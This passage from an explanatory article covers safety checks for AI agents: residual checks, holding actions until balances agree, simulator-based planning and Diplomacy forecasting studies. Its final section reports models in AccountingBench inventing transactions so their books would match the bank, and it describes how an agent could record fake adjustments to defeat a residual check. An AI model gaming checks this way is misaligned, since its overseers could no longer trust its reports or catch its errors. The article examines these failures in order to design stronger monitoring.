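| Constraints applied one after another | 0.67 | 2.91 |
| All constraints at once | about 0.00000000000001 | 2.98 |

The last method leaves only rounding error. The researchers stress that it guarantees only that the prediction meets the constraints they declared. It does not guarantee that the prediction is accurate or that they declared every constraint that matters. In the tank example, suppose 10 litres leaked out while the pump was running. The model's total of 90 litres would then be correct, and the projection would replace it with a wrong total and remove the only sign of the leak.

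Projection can also hide a coming overflow. Suppose a model correctly predicts that adding 100 litres to a tank holding 420 will make 520, and the software reduces this to the tank's capacity of 500. The forecast then shows a full tank and omits the 20 litres that would spill. The uncorrected 520 is the useful number for safety, because it shows that the agent shouldn't start the pump. Software can use corrected predictions for planning, but it should report the size of each correction and treat a large one as a warning.

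The researchers also tested their system on real rivers, using measurements from five stations in the Potomac basin. Over a calm month, a forecast that repeated the current flow was more accurate 90 minutes ahead than their system, with a typical error of 23 cubic feet per second compared with 29. Over 13 months that included severe floods, their system's error was 108, compared with 892 for the no-change forecast and more than 2,000 for the neural networks.

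This doesn't show that enforcing constraints improves forecasts. The only constraint the system enforced on the rivers was that flow can't be negative, so any advantage must have come from its rules about how water is stored and moves downstream. Also, in the longer test, the no-change forecast was off by 870 after 15 minutes, almost as much as after 90, although a river normally changes much less in 15 minutes. Something besides the floods may have made that baseline look worse.

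### Holding an action until the numbers agree

A residual is most useful for safety if it can stop the next action. Before acting, the agent records the state it expects and every flow it has included. Separate software then performs these steps:

1. It replays the flows from a starting balance that it reads from the bank, not from the agent's memory.
2. It checks the result against the agent's prediction and the limits.
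3. If both checks pass, it lets the agent take one small action, such as the first of the twelve payments.
4. It compares the new balance with the bank's.
5. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, it holds the remaining actions until someone has explained it.

The starting balance from the bank deals with Lobstar Wilde's problem, and the small first action deals with the forgotten fee. The tolerance for discrepancies should be lower for actions that are hard to undo. A shop can send out an order when its stock count is off by two lamps, but an agent shouldn't send an irreversible transfer when it can't explain part of the balance.

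Regulators already want similar controls for people. At Bithumb, a single employee was able to trigger a mistaken payout with one click. *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (Financial Services Commission, 2026) reports that South Korean officials then discussed inspecting whether exchanges verify payouts against a ledger, check them more than once and guard against human error.

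Holding actions for review has drawbacks, which depend heavily on the number of false alarms. Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a day and five are wrong. A check that catches 80% of the wrong payments and stops 2% of the correct ones will hold four wrong payments and about 20 correct ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. An employee could approve every held payment and be right about five times out of six, so employees may stop examining them. Listing expected fees and payments in transit reduces false alarms without raising the check's tolerance.

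Waiting isn't always safe, either. If the pump is already running and the software holds back the command to close the valve because two sensors disagree, the tank will overflow. In physical work, somebody has to decide in advance which state is safe and let the agent move to it even when its numbers don't agree.

### Whether better predictions lead to better actions

Predictions can help block bad actions. Agents can also use them to choose between actions, and several studies have measured how much this helps.

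Ruan and colleagues, who compared robots' predicted camera views with the real ones, also tried to use the predictions to pick better actions. The ideal method would carry out each candidate action and see which prediction came true, but a real robot can't undo one action to try the next. In their practical method, the model proposes eight actions, each with a predicted view of the result. Software averages the eight views and picks the action whose view is closest to the average. This measures agreement among predictions, so it will fail if most of them contain the same mistake.

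The method raised the success rate from 66.6% to 67.3% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and from 90.2% to 93.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, which simulates two-armed robots. The first gain is about eight more successes in 1,200 attempts, and either gain could be due to chance. But success rose as the robots considered more candidates, which is some evidence that the effect is real. Even the ideal method, which the researchers could run in the kitchen simulator, reached only 68.0% there.

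The predictions may not have been good enough. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed that problem by giving agents a perfect simulator. It copied the current environment so that the agent could try any action in the copy before taking it in the original. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes onto targets. The table shows results for five of the nine models they tested.

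| Model | Success without the simulator | Success with it | Tasks in which the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | almost all |

Six of the nine models did worse on average when they had the simulator, one did the same and two did slightly better. When the models had to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every type of task. The clearest benefit was for GPT-5 on the frozen lake, where success rose from 77% to 89%.

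The agents often simulated and planned repeatedly without making progress. They succeeded less often when they simulated more, though this may be partly because agents simulate more when a task is hard. Qian and colleagues also say the agents tended to simulate a single idea to confirm it instead of comparing several. The researchers suggest having the agent propose several possibilities and test each one.

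Other results support that suggestion. Exact predictions did help GPT-5 Nano in the amusement park simulation, where the software always compared five possible futures and chose the best. Agents on the imitation shopping site also did better when they tested the checkout in a simulator before paying. A fixed procedure for using predictions may work better than leaving their use up to the model. All the models in Qian and colleagues' tests are more than a year old, so newer ones may make better use of a simulator without such a procedure.

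### When other people act too

In all of these environments, little changes unless the agent acts. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and all the orders take effect at once. GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole next board correctly 40.5% of the time when it knew everyone's orders, but 7.5% of the time when it knew only one player's.

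The researchers then used language models to simulate games. A separate program chose the agent's orders for ten rounds, and a language model predicted the board after each round. The researchers counted a game as a success if the agent ended with at least as many supply centres (the territories that players compete for) as it started with. Finally, they replayed the agent's orders in the real game.

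| Simulator | Knows the other players' orders? | Success in the simulator | Success in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on past games | yes | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on past games | no | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | yes | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | no | 83.6% | 39.8% |

The same program succeeded in 65.0% of games when it played the real game directly. So when GPT-6-Sol had to guess the other players' orders, its forecasts were far too optimistic, and plans based on them did much worse than planning one round at a time from the real board. The replayed plans couldn't adapt to surprises, so an agent that looks at the board after every round should lose less.

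A consistency check wouldn't have exposed this optimism, because the researchers ended any simulated game that reached a physically invalid board and counted it as a failure. Every one of GPT-6-Sol's successful games therefore contained only valid boards.

Ni and colleagues also let the agent choose among up to ten sets of orders each round, using a simulator trained on 320,000 moments from past games. When the simulator was given the other players' orders, the agent did almost as well as it did with the real game's rules. Without them, it gained almost nothing. The more options the agent had, the better its chosen option looked in the simulator, but the real results didn't improve.

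An agent's forecast for the action it chooses tends to be more optimistic than its forecasts in general. Suppose a lamp shop's agent compares ten suppliers who would all earn it $100, and its forecasts are off by up to $50 in either direction. The agent picks the supplier with the highest forecast, which will be too high, perhaps $145. The more suppliers it compares, the further the highest forecast tends to be from the true $100. A tester should therefore measure errors on chosen actions separately.

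The second part of the study used Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Over 24 hours, no model's price forecasts had a smaller average error than assuming no change. A trading agent can therefore record exactly how many shares it holds and still forecast their value no better than by copying today's price.

Learning to predict did improve play in one experiment. Ni and colleagues trained a small model to play Diplomacy from 1,000 successful games, and it succeeded in 47.5% of its own games. Training it first to predict boards raised this to 55.0% with 20,000 examples and 59.5% with 320,000. Each figure is uncertain because it comes from 200 games, but the model with the most prediction training also played best.

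### Harms that leave the numbers intact

A check can detect only harms that change a quantity it covers. If an agent pays the right amount to a fraudster, the books still balance and agree with the bank. The agent Lobstar Wilde made a numerical error in the amount it sent, but even the $300 it intended to send would have gone to a stranger who, according to Pash, had made up a story about a sick uncle.

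Quantitative checks miss most harms in the physical world. Qian and colleagues imagine a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke, and the wind blows loose papers into a spill. This breaks no conservation law. A check on mass would also miss a robot that puts the correct ten boxes on a shelf but crushes one. Agents need separate rules to prevent these harms, such as a list of approved recipients or a limit on how hard a gripper may press.

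Agents can also defeat a check by changing the numbers. In AccountingBench, models invented transactions to make their books agree with the bank. In FinBalance, telling models about the differences in their balance sheets made them worse at noticing contradictory documents. A system that holds payments until the residual is small gives an agent the same reason to adjust its figures. In the fee example, the agent could record a $400 "adjustment" after every payment. The books would then match the bank, even though nobody had asked what the $400 was for or whether ten payments were the most the company could afford.

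Several measures make this harder. The software can lock each forecast before the action so the agent can't revise it. It can read the bank's record directly instead of relying on the agent's copy. It can also require a verified document for every correcting entry. The agent that makes the payments shouldn't be able to change the tolerance.

The company shouldn't reward the agent for small residuals alone, either. An agent that makes no payments predicts its balance perfectly, just as the stuck robots in Ruan and colleagues' tests had very accurate forecasts. The company also has to count the bills the agent should have paid but didn't.
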